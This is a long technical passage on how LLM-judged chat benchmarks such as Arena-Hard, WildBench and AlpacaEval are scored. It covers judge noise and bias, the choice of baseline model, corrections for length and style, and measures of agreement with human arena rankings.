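Norman and colleagues tested newer judges, including models from early 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa:

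κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, the judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

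The choice of judge therefore seems to matter most when recognizing the better answer requires solving the problem. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Well over half of Arena-Hard's first version is coding and debugging, so a judge that predicts preferences about essays well could still be a poor choice for it. However, Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, which may have made those models look worse on hard problems than they normally are.

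Norman and colleagues also warn that simple percentages exaggerate agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But at that level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so kappa values may be low largely because judges are bad at recognizing when people see no difference.

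### Judges that favor their own model family

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family, which would distort any ranking that includes several companies' models. Li and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing GPT-4-Turbo's ranking with the arena's ranking for hard prompts. The judge placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than voters did, and four Anthropic models an average of one place lower. The paper gives the Anthropic figure as 0.8, apparently because it divides the total by five instead of four.

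When Gemini 1.5 Pro was added as a second judge alongside GPT-4-Turbo, the OpenAI models ranked on average 0.4 places too low and the Anthropic models half a place too high. These average errors are smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo alone, but the combined judges placed Claude 2.1 three places too high, a larger error than GPT-4-Turbo alone made for any model.

With so few models, these shifts could be chance. They also don't show why a judge prefers certain answers. GPT-4-Turbo might favor OpenAI's models because their answers are familiar to it, or because they happen to share a style it rates highly. Yagubyan's data are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini usually chose the answer labeled A on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan reads mainly as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written all of the A answers, so it may have been favoring its own.

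A better test would collect verdicts on the same answers from human voters and from judge models of several families. If a judge favors its own family's answers more than both the voters and the other judges do, self-preference is the likely explanation.

A judge that adds a constant bonus to one model family's scores distorts rankings of competing companies' models. The bonus largely cancels out when a developer compares two versions of its own model, unless one version has learned a style that the judge scores higher.

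### Running the same judge twice

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much Arena-Hard's results change when the answers stay the same. The study used 500 prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard, with fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the baseline. The published comparison between the two models was close to 50%, so many prompts were close calls. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 with temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, set to zero.

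Yorke combined three choices to make eight sets of instructions:

- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- an explanation before the verdict, or the verdict alone
- no description of the task, or a statement that it was a coding task

The judge ran twice with each set of instructions and a third time with the usual ones. All 17 runs took place on one day in October 2026. For each prompt, Yorke converted the two verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged them. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. A separate formula converted the averages for all prompts into an overall score from 0 to 100.

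The three runs with the usual instructions gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. An average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two of these runs, even with the same setup. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because the way companies run models on their servers can introduce small differences.

Most changes were between a tie and a win or loss. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Part of the change comes from the scoring rule, which counts a prompt as a win if the judge calls a tie in one order and a slight win in the other. Counting those cases as ties reduces the rate only to 19.3%.

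Verdicts changed most often on close calls. A rerun changed the verdict on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties but only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. In another 2026 study, Ayyagari reran four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, according to Yorke. A figure near 20% is therefore probably too high for less evenly matched pairs of models.

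A one-point change can still alter a model's rank when scores are close. Yorke used Arena-Hard's scoring method to rank GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models with published judgments. Its rank varied across the three unchanged runs (11th, 7th and 11th of 28) because several nearby models scored within about two points of it.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to grade samples of 200 answers ten times. The uncertainty in the average grades was small compared with the range of scores across all models, but similar to the gap between models ranked next to each other. The study therefore recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

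### Why errors cancel in a score but not in a verdict

Each prompt contributes only one five-hundredth of Yorke's overall score, and random errors go in both directions. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, with 56 moving toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini.

One step on the five-step scale is worth 25 points for a prompt. If all 105 of these prompts had moved one step in the same direction, the overall score would have changed by 105 × 25 / 500 = 5.25 points. Most of the movements cancel, so one-step moves would give a net change of only 7 × 25 / 500 = 0.35 points. The actual change was about 1.2 points because prompts moved by different amounts and some moved without changing outcome.

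The random error in an average of n verdicts is about 1/√n times the error in a single verdict, or about one twenty-second with 500 prompts. Averaging doesn't make the individual verdicts more accurate, so a developer can use the overall score to compare two models and still be badly misled by a list of the prompts on which a new version got worse.

A single verdict can be badly wrong, as a case from an earlier set of Yorke's runs shows. A programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, while o3-mini's passed them all. The judge still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win, then reversed its verdict in a later run.

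Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict can make individual verdicts more stable. If there are only two possible verdicts and the judge gives the more common one with probability p, a majority of three independent judgments gives that verdict with probability 3p² − 2p³. This raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90, but for a close call it raises it only from 0.55 to 0.57.

Yagubyan's results follow this pattern. A single judgment matched the majority verdict of 50 about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 judgments on average, but on the less stable half of the tasks even 50 were not enough. The tasks had deliberately similar answers, and the judges ran at a higher temperature than Yorke's. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

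Repetition does not correct errors that always go in the same direction. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they reran, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. Similarly, a judge that consistently prefers long answers would make the same mistake on every run, and adding prompts would not remove that bias.

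### Changing the instructions

Yorke's other instruction sets show how much a score depends on choices that a builder might consider minor:

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the usual setup | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | – | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.4 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
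| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Verdict only, coding description | −3.5 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only, coding description | −3.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

Some outcomes would have differed even without new instructions, so Yorke subtracted the average rerun rate of the two setups. For the accuracy-first criteria, that gives 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points. The coding description added only 3.8 points, mostly on mathematics prompts, where the description was false.

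Asking for the verdict alone had by far the largest effect, at 28.2 points. The judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5%. Its verdicts also became much more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate, and Yorke had no human votes to check them against. The shorter instructions also left out the steps of writing an answer and correcting mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

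Only 26.4% of the prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 runs. Yagubyan made smaller changes to the wording of the judge's instructions, without intending to change their meaning, and the preferred answer still switched in five of 20 cases.

In separate runs from May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with other judges. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the overall score by only 0.2 points but altered 38.3% of the outcomes. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered 35.0% of the outcomes and lowered the score by 4.0 points. Similar overall scores are therefore poor evidence that two judges grade individual answers the same way.

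### What to repeat and report

How many repetitions a suite needs depends on whether its users care about the overall score or about individual verdicts. If prompts and judgments vary independently, the variance of a score is roughly

(σₚ² + σⱼ² / r) / n

where σₚ² is the variation between prompts, σⱼ² is the judge's random variation on a single prompt, r is the number of runs and n is the number of prompts. More runs reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. A builder who wants a more precise score should therefore usually spend extra money on new prompts. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring the judge's noise and for stabilizing individual verdicts.

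Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero. Builders should turn off caching, or the system may return a stored verdict. Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard costs $20 per model, so three runs would cost $60. Builders would only need to do this for a few closely ranked models and publish the range of each model's scores and the share of prompts whose outcome changed.

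Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative instructions in advance and also running each one twice. A builder can then report how much changing the instructions moves the score and how many outcomes it alters beyond the judge's normal variation. If a two-point lead disappears when the judge puts accuracy first, readers should know that the lead depends on the instructions.

Arena-Hard's published margins of error are about two to three points either way for models in the middle of the ranking. They come from resampling the judge's verdicts, so they already include its random variation. They do not cover a change of judge or instructions, which moved Yorke's score by up to four points. Every score should therefore come with the judge's exact version, its full instructions and an explanation of how ties and unreadable verdicts were treated.

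None of these repetitions can show that the judge shares people's preferences. Testing that requires human votes on some of the same answers, preferably answers from the models being compared. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends collecting new human judgments for every edition of a leaderboard, because a judge that worked well for one group of models may fail on the next. For a suite like Arena-Hard, even a few hundred votes on answers from closely ranked models would test the judge where its verdicts are least certain.

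## Turning verdicts into a score: baseline models, answer length and formatting

A judge's verdict covers one prompt and two answers. To rank models, a benchmark suite has to combine thousands of these verdicts into one score per model. The method used to combine them can change the ranking even if every verdict stays the same.

### Why suites use a baseline model

The most thorough method would compare every model with every other one. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so a suite of 750 prompts would need 173,250 verdicts. If the judge instead compares 21 of the models with the remaining one as a fixed baseline, it needs only 15,750 verdicts (21 × 750). Adding one new model to a finished leaderboard of 22 then takes 750 verdicts instead of 16,500.

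This shortcut assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A would also beat B. Judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual prompts, but the violations may largely even out over hundreds of prompts.

The baseline also has to be close in ability to the tested models. Suppose model A's answer to a prompt deserves 6 points out of ten and model B's deserves 7. A baseline answer worth 6.5 beats A's and loses to B's, which separates the two models. A baseline answer worth 9 beats both, and one worth 2 loses to both, so the prompt does little to tell A and B apart. Recording the size of each win recovers some of the lost information, because A may lose clearly to a strong baseline and B only slightly.

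### WB-Reward and its three baselines

WB-Reward converts the judge's five ratings, from much better to much worse than the baseline's answer, into +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The score is the average over all tasks, which the leaderboard multiplies by 100. If a model has three clear wins, three slight wins, two ties, one slight loss and one clear loss on ten tasks, its score is (3 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 1) / 10 = 0.3, or 30 points. A model with six slight wins and four ties gets the same score, although its answers are much more consistent.

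Lin and colleagues expected a single baseline to give noisy and biased results, so they chose three models of different strengths. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, an older open model. GPT-4o's overall WB-Reward is the average, (1.5 + 46.3 + 59.3) / 3 = 35.7.

The published scores show that each baseline is best at separating models near its own level. These are the gaps in WB-Reward between two fairly strong models and between two weak ones:

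| Pair | Against GPT-4-Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.2 | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B over Gemma 2B | 9.4 | 17.8 | 24.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo beats both Gemma models on most tasks, so their scores against it can't differ much. Llama 2 70B usually loses to both models in the stronger pair, so their scores against it can't differ much either.

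The choice of baseline can also change the ranking. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Llama 3 70B when Haiku was the baseline (34.3 to 31.9), but lower with the other two. Averaged across all three, Llama 3 70B led by 21.0 to 20.1, although Opus's arena rating was 19 points higher.

Using three baselines triples the number of comparisons, and the extra comparisons may not have been worth running. Across 14 models, WB-Reward with Haiku as the only baseline had a Pearson correlation of 0.974 with arena ratings. The correlation was 0.973 for the average of all three baselines, 0.965 for Llama 2 70B alone and 0.961 for GPT-4-Turbo alone. These differences are too small to rank the baselines, but they provide no evidence that adding a very strong and a weak baseline to a middling one helps.

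WildBench's *WB-Elo Computation* describes a score that needs no baseline model. It converts the grades for models' individual answers into virtual comparisons between the models, then uses these to update chess-style ratings. Models already on Arena start from their Arena rating, and all others start from 1000. This may help to place a new model, but the scores of models already on Arena partly depend on their Arena ratings, so a high correlation with those ratings would be weak evidence that the score predicts them.

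### How Arena-Hard computes its score

The first version of Arena-Hard has a single baseline, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. A copy of the scoring script on Hugging Face, adapted for a leaderboard with a different baseline, works in four steps:

1. It turns each verdict into recorded games. A slight preference becomes one win and a strong preference three wins. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and the script skips verdicts it cannot read.
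2. It fits Bradley-Terry ratings to all the games.
3. It converts each rating into an expected win rate against the baseline, using the same formula as Arena.
4. It draws a new set of games at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ratings. It does this 100 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

Arena explains in the Arena-Hard announcement that counting large losses more heavily than small ones helps to separate models. Because of this weighting, an Arena-Hard score is not simply the share of prompts on which a model beat the baseline. Suppose a model's 1,000 verdicts are 300 strong wins, 250 slight wins, 150 ties, 200 slight losses and 100 strong losses. Each strong win or loss counts as three games, and each tie counts as half a win. The model therefore has 3 × 300 + 250 + 75 = 1,225 wins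 out of 1,800 weighted games, a score of 68.1%. If strong and slight verdicts counted equally, its score would be 62.5%.

With only one baseline, the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't change the score. Each tested model is compared only with the baseline, so its best-fitting rating reproduces its share of weighted wins, and step 3 turns the rating back into that share. The fit becomes useful when builders add terms shared by all models, as in style control.

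This copy of the script understates the margin of error because it resamples the three games from a strong verdict as if they were independent, although they come from a single decision by the judge. In the example above, this gives a margin of about 2.0 points either way, while resampling whole verdicts would give about 3.1. Even 3.1 is probably too small, because the two verdicts on the same prompt are not independent either. If the original script resamples in the same way, Arena-Hard's published margins are also too small.

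The baseline, GPT-4-0314, always scores exactly 50% with no margin of error. LMSYS notes that this is only because the model is the reference point. The lack of a margin doesn't mean its ability was measured more precisely than the other models'.

Collecting more verdicts can also make the margins of error misleading. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, studied scores that pool several judges of unequal reliability. In their model, judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

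σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s is a model's quality and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. A judge with γₖ near zero picks winners almost at random. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit assumes that all judges have the same sensitivity. In simulations, this assumption biased the scores. More comparisons shrank the margins of error but did not remove the bias, so the margins contained the true score less and less often. This is a risk for any suite that pools judges with equal weight. Xu and colleagues avoid it by estimating each judge's sensitivity together with the models' scores.

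Other programs that compute an Arena-Hard score may leave out parts of the procedure. The version in Argilla's *Benchmarking with distilabel* uses the same weights but counts only the first of the two verdicts on each prompt, so it does not offset position bias. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the official leaderboard.

### How much the choice of baseline matters

Benchmark builders often choose one of the strongest available models as the baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. Five open judge models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, compared the answers of 22 models in all 231 pairings, producing 866,250 verdicts.

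With these data, they could treat each of the 22 models in turn as the baseline and rank the models using only the comparisons that involved it. They then measured how closely each ranking matched two others: the one that the same judge produced from all pairs, and the arena ranking of September 2025. These are the results for five of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Kendall's tau with the all-pairs ranking | Kendall's tau with the arena ranking | Informative verdicts |
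|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline by both measures. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was the second worst at reproducing the all-pairs ranking. With Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, 5 of the 231 pairs came out in a different order than in the all-pairs ranking, compared with 21 for o3. The other judges gave a similar pattern, with the best results for baselines in the middle of the ranking. A smaller test with AlpacaEval's prompts and 11 models did too, with tau ranging from 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.600 for Falcon 40B, an old and weak model.

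The last column of the table helps explain this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if their answers receive different verdicts against the baseline. If the models always finished in the same order and the judge gave only wins and losses, a baseline with k of the n other models above it would lead the judge to give different verdicts to k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 21 other models, a baseline in the middle would separate 110 of the 210 pairs, one with two models above it would separate 38, and the strongest model would separate none.

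Real results are less extreme because the order varies from prompt to prompt and the judge distinguishes slight from clear wins. Still, o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts, the other models' results differed only in how badly each model lost.

### Is the baseline as important as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. When they ranked the models using all pairs, the best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.514 with the arena ranking and the worst judge's had 0.333, a gap of 0.181. For a given judge, the gap in tau between the best and worst baselines ranged from 0.181 to 0.305.

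This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the baseline, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges, even if both choices matter equally. The worst baseline, o3, is also an outlier. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using o3 as the baseline gave a tau of 0.324 with the arena ranking, while the next-worst baseline gave 0.381 and the average was 0.480.

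The differences among the better baselines are probably mostly noise. Qwen3 32B's ranking matched the arena ranking better than DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking did (0.581 against 0.495), even though the all-pairs ranking used 11 times as many verdicts. It is therefore more useful to avoid a baseline at either end of the ranking than to search for the best one.

By this standard, Arena-Hard's choices of baseline were reasonable. o3-mini, the baseline in Yorke's tests of the second version, has the highest share of informative verdicts in the study. On the leaderboard Li and colleagues published for the first version, 16 models scored above the baseline, GPT-4-0314, and more than 30 scored below it. But a fixed baseline falls down the ranking as new models appear. Replacing it restores the suite's ability to separate the top models, but makes new scores incomparable with old ones.

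### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a good baseline leaves many prompts uninformative, so a suite needs more prompts. Suppose one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a suite needs 617 informative prompts to detect this with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With o3-mini as the baseline, 61% of prompts are informative, so the suite needs about 1,010 prompts in total, compared with about 1,370 for o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts. If the better model wins 60% of the informative prompts, 250 to 340 prompts in total are enough, depending on the baseline.

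A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. For the smaller difference and an average baseline, it needs 930 instead of 1,143, which is still more than the suite has. The second version of Arena-Hard can therefore tell clearly unequal models apart, but not close competitors.

Adding prompts does not make up for a poor baseline. Averaged over all baselines, agreement with the arena ranking rose as the researchers added prompts, and at about 600 prompts it was nearly as high as the all-pairs ranking's agreement with the arena. With o3 as the baseline, agreement stayed far lower even with all 750 prompts. Adding baselines did help, but with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, starting with an average baseline instead of the strongest model improved the match with the all-pairs ranking more than adding baselines did.

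Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend different designs for different purposes:

- To test a new training method against an existing one, use one of the two models as the baseline and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- To compare three models, judge all three pairs. This takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline.
- To answer a few specific questions about a larger group, compare only the relevant pairs.
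- To rank four or more models, choose a baseline from the middle of the group and publish its share of informative verdicts.

A builder who doesn't know which models rank in the middle can find out with a small test. In the study, estimates of the baselines' informativeness from only ten prompts and eight models had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. The ten-prompt samples also consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

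For a developer choosing between versions of one model, the previous version is a natural baseline. It is close in ability to the new ones, and a win against it is direct evidence that a new version is better.

### Why longer answers raise the score

A baseline also sets the length that other answers are compared against. GPT-4-0314's answers on Arena-Hard averaged 423 tokens, while the 16 models that scored above it averaged from 541 to 696. A judge biased toward long answers would favor all 16, whether or not their answers were better. But length alone is not enough to win, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 861 tokens and scored only 21.3%.

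In an early experiment on answer length, the Arena-Hard team told GPT-3.5-Turbo either to explain everything in as much detail as possible or to be chatty. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the detailed version's win rate against GPT-4-0314 rose above 40%. The chatty version also wrote longer answers, but its win rate barely changed. The team concluded that length is not the only factor, and that the judges may have preferred the detailed answers because they were more helpful.

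Lin and colleagues use examples from the WildBench leaderboard to argue against length bias. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost equal length, about 2,970 characters, but ranked 33rd and 5th of 40. Yi-1.5-6B wrote the fourth-longest answers but ranked 29th. These examples show that other qualities matter more than length, but they don't rule out a smaller bonus for long answers, which could reverse the order of two similar models.

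### WildBench's length rule

WildBench corrects for length by adjusting individual verdicts. If the judge slightly prefers an answer that is more than K characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie. Clear wins stay as they are. With K = 500, a slight win for an answer of 2,800 characters over one of 2,200 becomes a tie, while a slight win over one of 2,400 still counts.

Lin and colleagues tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters as well as no limit, and 500 gave the highest correlation with arena ratings. For the average of all three baselines, the rule raised the Pearson correlation over 14 models only from 0.973 to 0.976. The correlation for the top six models stayed at 0.984, and the Spearman correlation over all 14 fell from 0.978 to 0.974. The rule does little harm, but these results don't show that it improves the ranking.

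The rule is easy to understand, and visitors to the leaderboard can set their own K if they prefer shorter answers. But the same character limit applies to every task, even though an extra 500 characters doubles the length of a short reply and is hardly noticeable in a long essay. A single character at the limit can also change a verdict.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's correction, which comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), estimates the effect of length instead of setting a limit. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified form:

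P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + instruction term + length term)

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The length term depends on tanh(ΔL / sd), where ΔL is the difference in length and sd is the standard deviation of such differences. Tanh levels off quickly, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.995 at three. A model whose answers are already much longer than the baseline's therefore gets little extra correction if they become longer still.

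According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. The corrected score still depended on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length instructions, then varied only the requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper treats this as manipulation of the score. But a tight limit forces a model to leave things out, so quality may also have changed with length, and a good correction should preserve that part of the difference.

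### Style control

Arena and Arena-Hard correct for formatting as well as length. Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values measure the strength of the models. The z values measure how the two answers differ in four features: length in tokens, and the density of headers, bold text and lists in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The γ values measure how much each feature influences the outcome. Fitting estimates the β and γ values together, but the ranking uses only β, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same style.

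For each feature f, the calculation starts from the relative difference

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

and then puts it on a common scale. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020 ≈ 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60 ≈ 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two cases alike, because the absolute difference is 20 tokens in both. Li and colleagues prefer relative differences for this reason.

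Suppose the length coefficient γ is 0.5 and model A's answer is one unit longer on the common scale. If the models are equally strong and the answers have the same formatting, A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 62% of the time. Style control attributes A's advantage to length and rates the models as equal. In Li and colleagues' analysis, length had the largest effect of the four features.

The same formula works for human votes and for a judge's verdicts, but each needs its own γ values because people and judges may reward style differently. *RSI Arena* (2026), which collects its own votes, estimates new values for each stage of the project instead of reusing those Arena published in 2024. It reports that Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. Most visitors now see that ranking, so a suite that tries to predict it should also apply style control.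 Li and colleagues found 98.6% agreement between a suite's ranking and Arena's when both were style-controlled.

### Testing style control with changed instructions

To find out whether developers could raise a score through style alone, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions and ran Arena-Hard with each. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
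|---|---|---|---|
| None of the special instructions | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| As much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the ordinary score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. None of the instructions improved the controlled score, and the same was true for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot inflate a style-controlled score by changing length or Markdown. The test supports that conclusion only for simple instructions. A developer could still train a model to use features that the correction does not measure, such as a confident tone or flattery.

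The Markdown result suggests that style control can also overcorrect. Asking for more Markdown hardly changed the ordinary score (44.5 to 44.9), so the judge barely rewarded the extra formatting. But with style control, the Markdown version scored 6.8 points lower than the version without special instructions. Style control subtracts the average effect of formatting, estimated over many models and prompts, so a model that uses far more headers than others can lose points even when the headers didn't raise its score.

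Style control also reduced the correlation between a model's Arena-Hard score and its average answer length from 0.36 to 0.19. Zero correlation would not necessarily be better, since stronger models' answers may be longer because they contain more information.

Some programs that run Arena-Hard, such as EvalScope, do not support style-controlled win rates, so anyone who publishes a score should state whether it includes style control.

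### When length is worth having

All of these corrections can penalize answers that are longer because they are better. Someone who asks how to repair a boiler may prefer the longer of two answers because it includes a safety step that the other leaves out. A regression can show that longer answers win more often, but not whether people or judges liked the extra words or the extra content, so the correction may remove credit for real quality as well as for padding.

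Among the 14 models in WildBench's comparison, average answer length had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with arena ratings. This may be because better models include more useful information, which makes their answers longer, or because voters are impressed by length itself.

Style control still gives a higher β to a model that gives better answers at the same length. It also prevents one sentence in a prompt from raising a model's score by nine points when the sentence adds nothing to what the model knows. This is a good reason to use it when comparing the abilities of different models. The case for it is weaker when a developer wants to know which version of an assistant users will choose, because users see the answers as they are, including their length.

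*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in each prompt, which would remove some of the ambiguity. If a user asks for 200 words, the judge can treat a 600-word answer as a mistake. But most real queries don't specify a length, so adding one makes them less representative of what people ask.

A more direct test would have people vote on the ordinary and the detailed answers of Llama 3.1 70B. If they preferred the detailed ones about as strongly as GPT-4-Turbo did, the nine-point gain would correctly predict user preference, and removing it would make the prediction worse. If they showed no preference, the gain would be a bias of the judge. Until someone runs such a test for a particular group of users, builders should publish both scores so readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on style.

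## Measuring agreement with human rankings

The evidence offered for each suite includes a number for how well its scores match arena ratings. Numbers such as "98.6% agreement" and "a correlation of 0.96" may not be comparable, because they can come from different formulas, sets of models and versions of the arena ranking.

### Six measures on one small example

Suppose four models have these arena ratings, each with a margin of error of 5 points either way, and these scores on an invented suite:

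| Model | Arena rating | Suite score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1260 | 60 |
| B | 1245 | 64 |
| C | 1150 | 40 |
| D | 1050 | 15 |

The suite puts A and B in the wrong order and every other pair in the right order.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x is the arena rating, y is the suite score, and the bars mark averages. In the example, r is 0.99 because a four-point error is small compared with a range of 49 points. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use only the order of the models. Two models are each one place off, so rho is 0.8. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of models and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

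None of these three numbers depends on how precise the suite's scores are. Li and colleagues therefore use three further measures.

**Separability** is the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Suppose a suite scores four models, each with a margin of 3 points. If A scores 60 and B scores 64, their intervals (57 to 63 and 61 to 67) overlap. If the other five pairs do not overlap, separability is 83%. This test is stricter than an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. With equal margins, it requires a gap of twice the margin (6 points here), while the significance test requires about 1.4 times the margin.

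**Agreement with confidence** is the measure that showed that selected prompts work better than random ones. In the example, the arena separates all six pairs. The suite gets five of them right and cannot separate the sixth, which counts as 0, so agreement is also 83%. LMSYS confirms in its launch post that the average covers only the pairs the arena can separate.

**The pairwise Brier score** treats the suite as a forecaster. Resampling the suite's results gives a probability p that model i will rank below model j, and the score is the average squared error over N pairs:

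Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢⱼ − oᵢⱼ)²

The outcome o is 1 if model i ranks below model j in the arena, and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the example, a four-point lead with margins of 3 points gives B a 97% chance of being the better model. B is in fact worse, so the pair adds 0.97² ≈ 0.94 to the sum. The other five pairs add almost nothing, and the average is 0.16.

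If the scores stay the same but their margins grow from 3 to 13 points, the six measures change as follows:

| Measure | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separability | 83% | 33% |
| Agreement with confidence | 83% | 33% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The noisier suite has the better Brier score because it gives B only a 67% chance of being the better model, so it is penalized less when B is actually worse. But it can separate only two pairs of models, which makes it much less useful for choosing between them.

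### Why MT-Bench's high correlation is misleading

Li and colleagues applied these measures to three suites, using 20 models and the arena's English ranking of April 13, 2024. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau also gives the number of pairs in the wrong order:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
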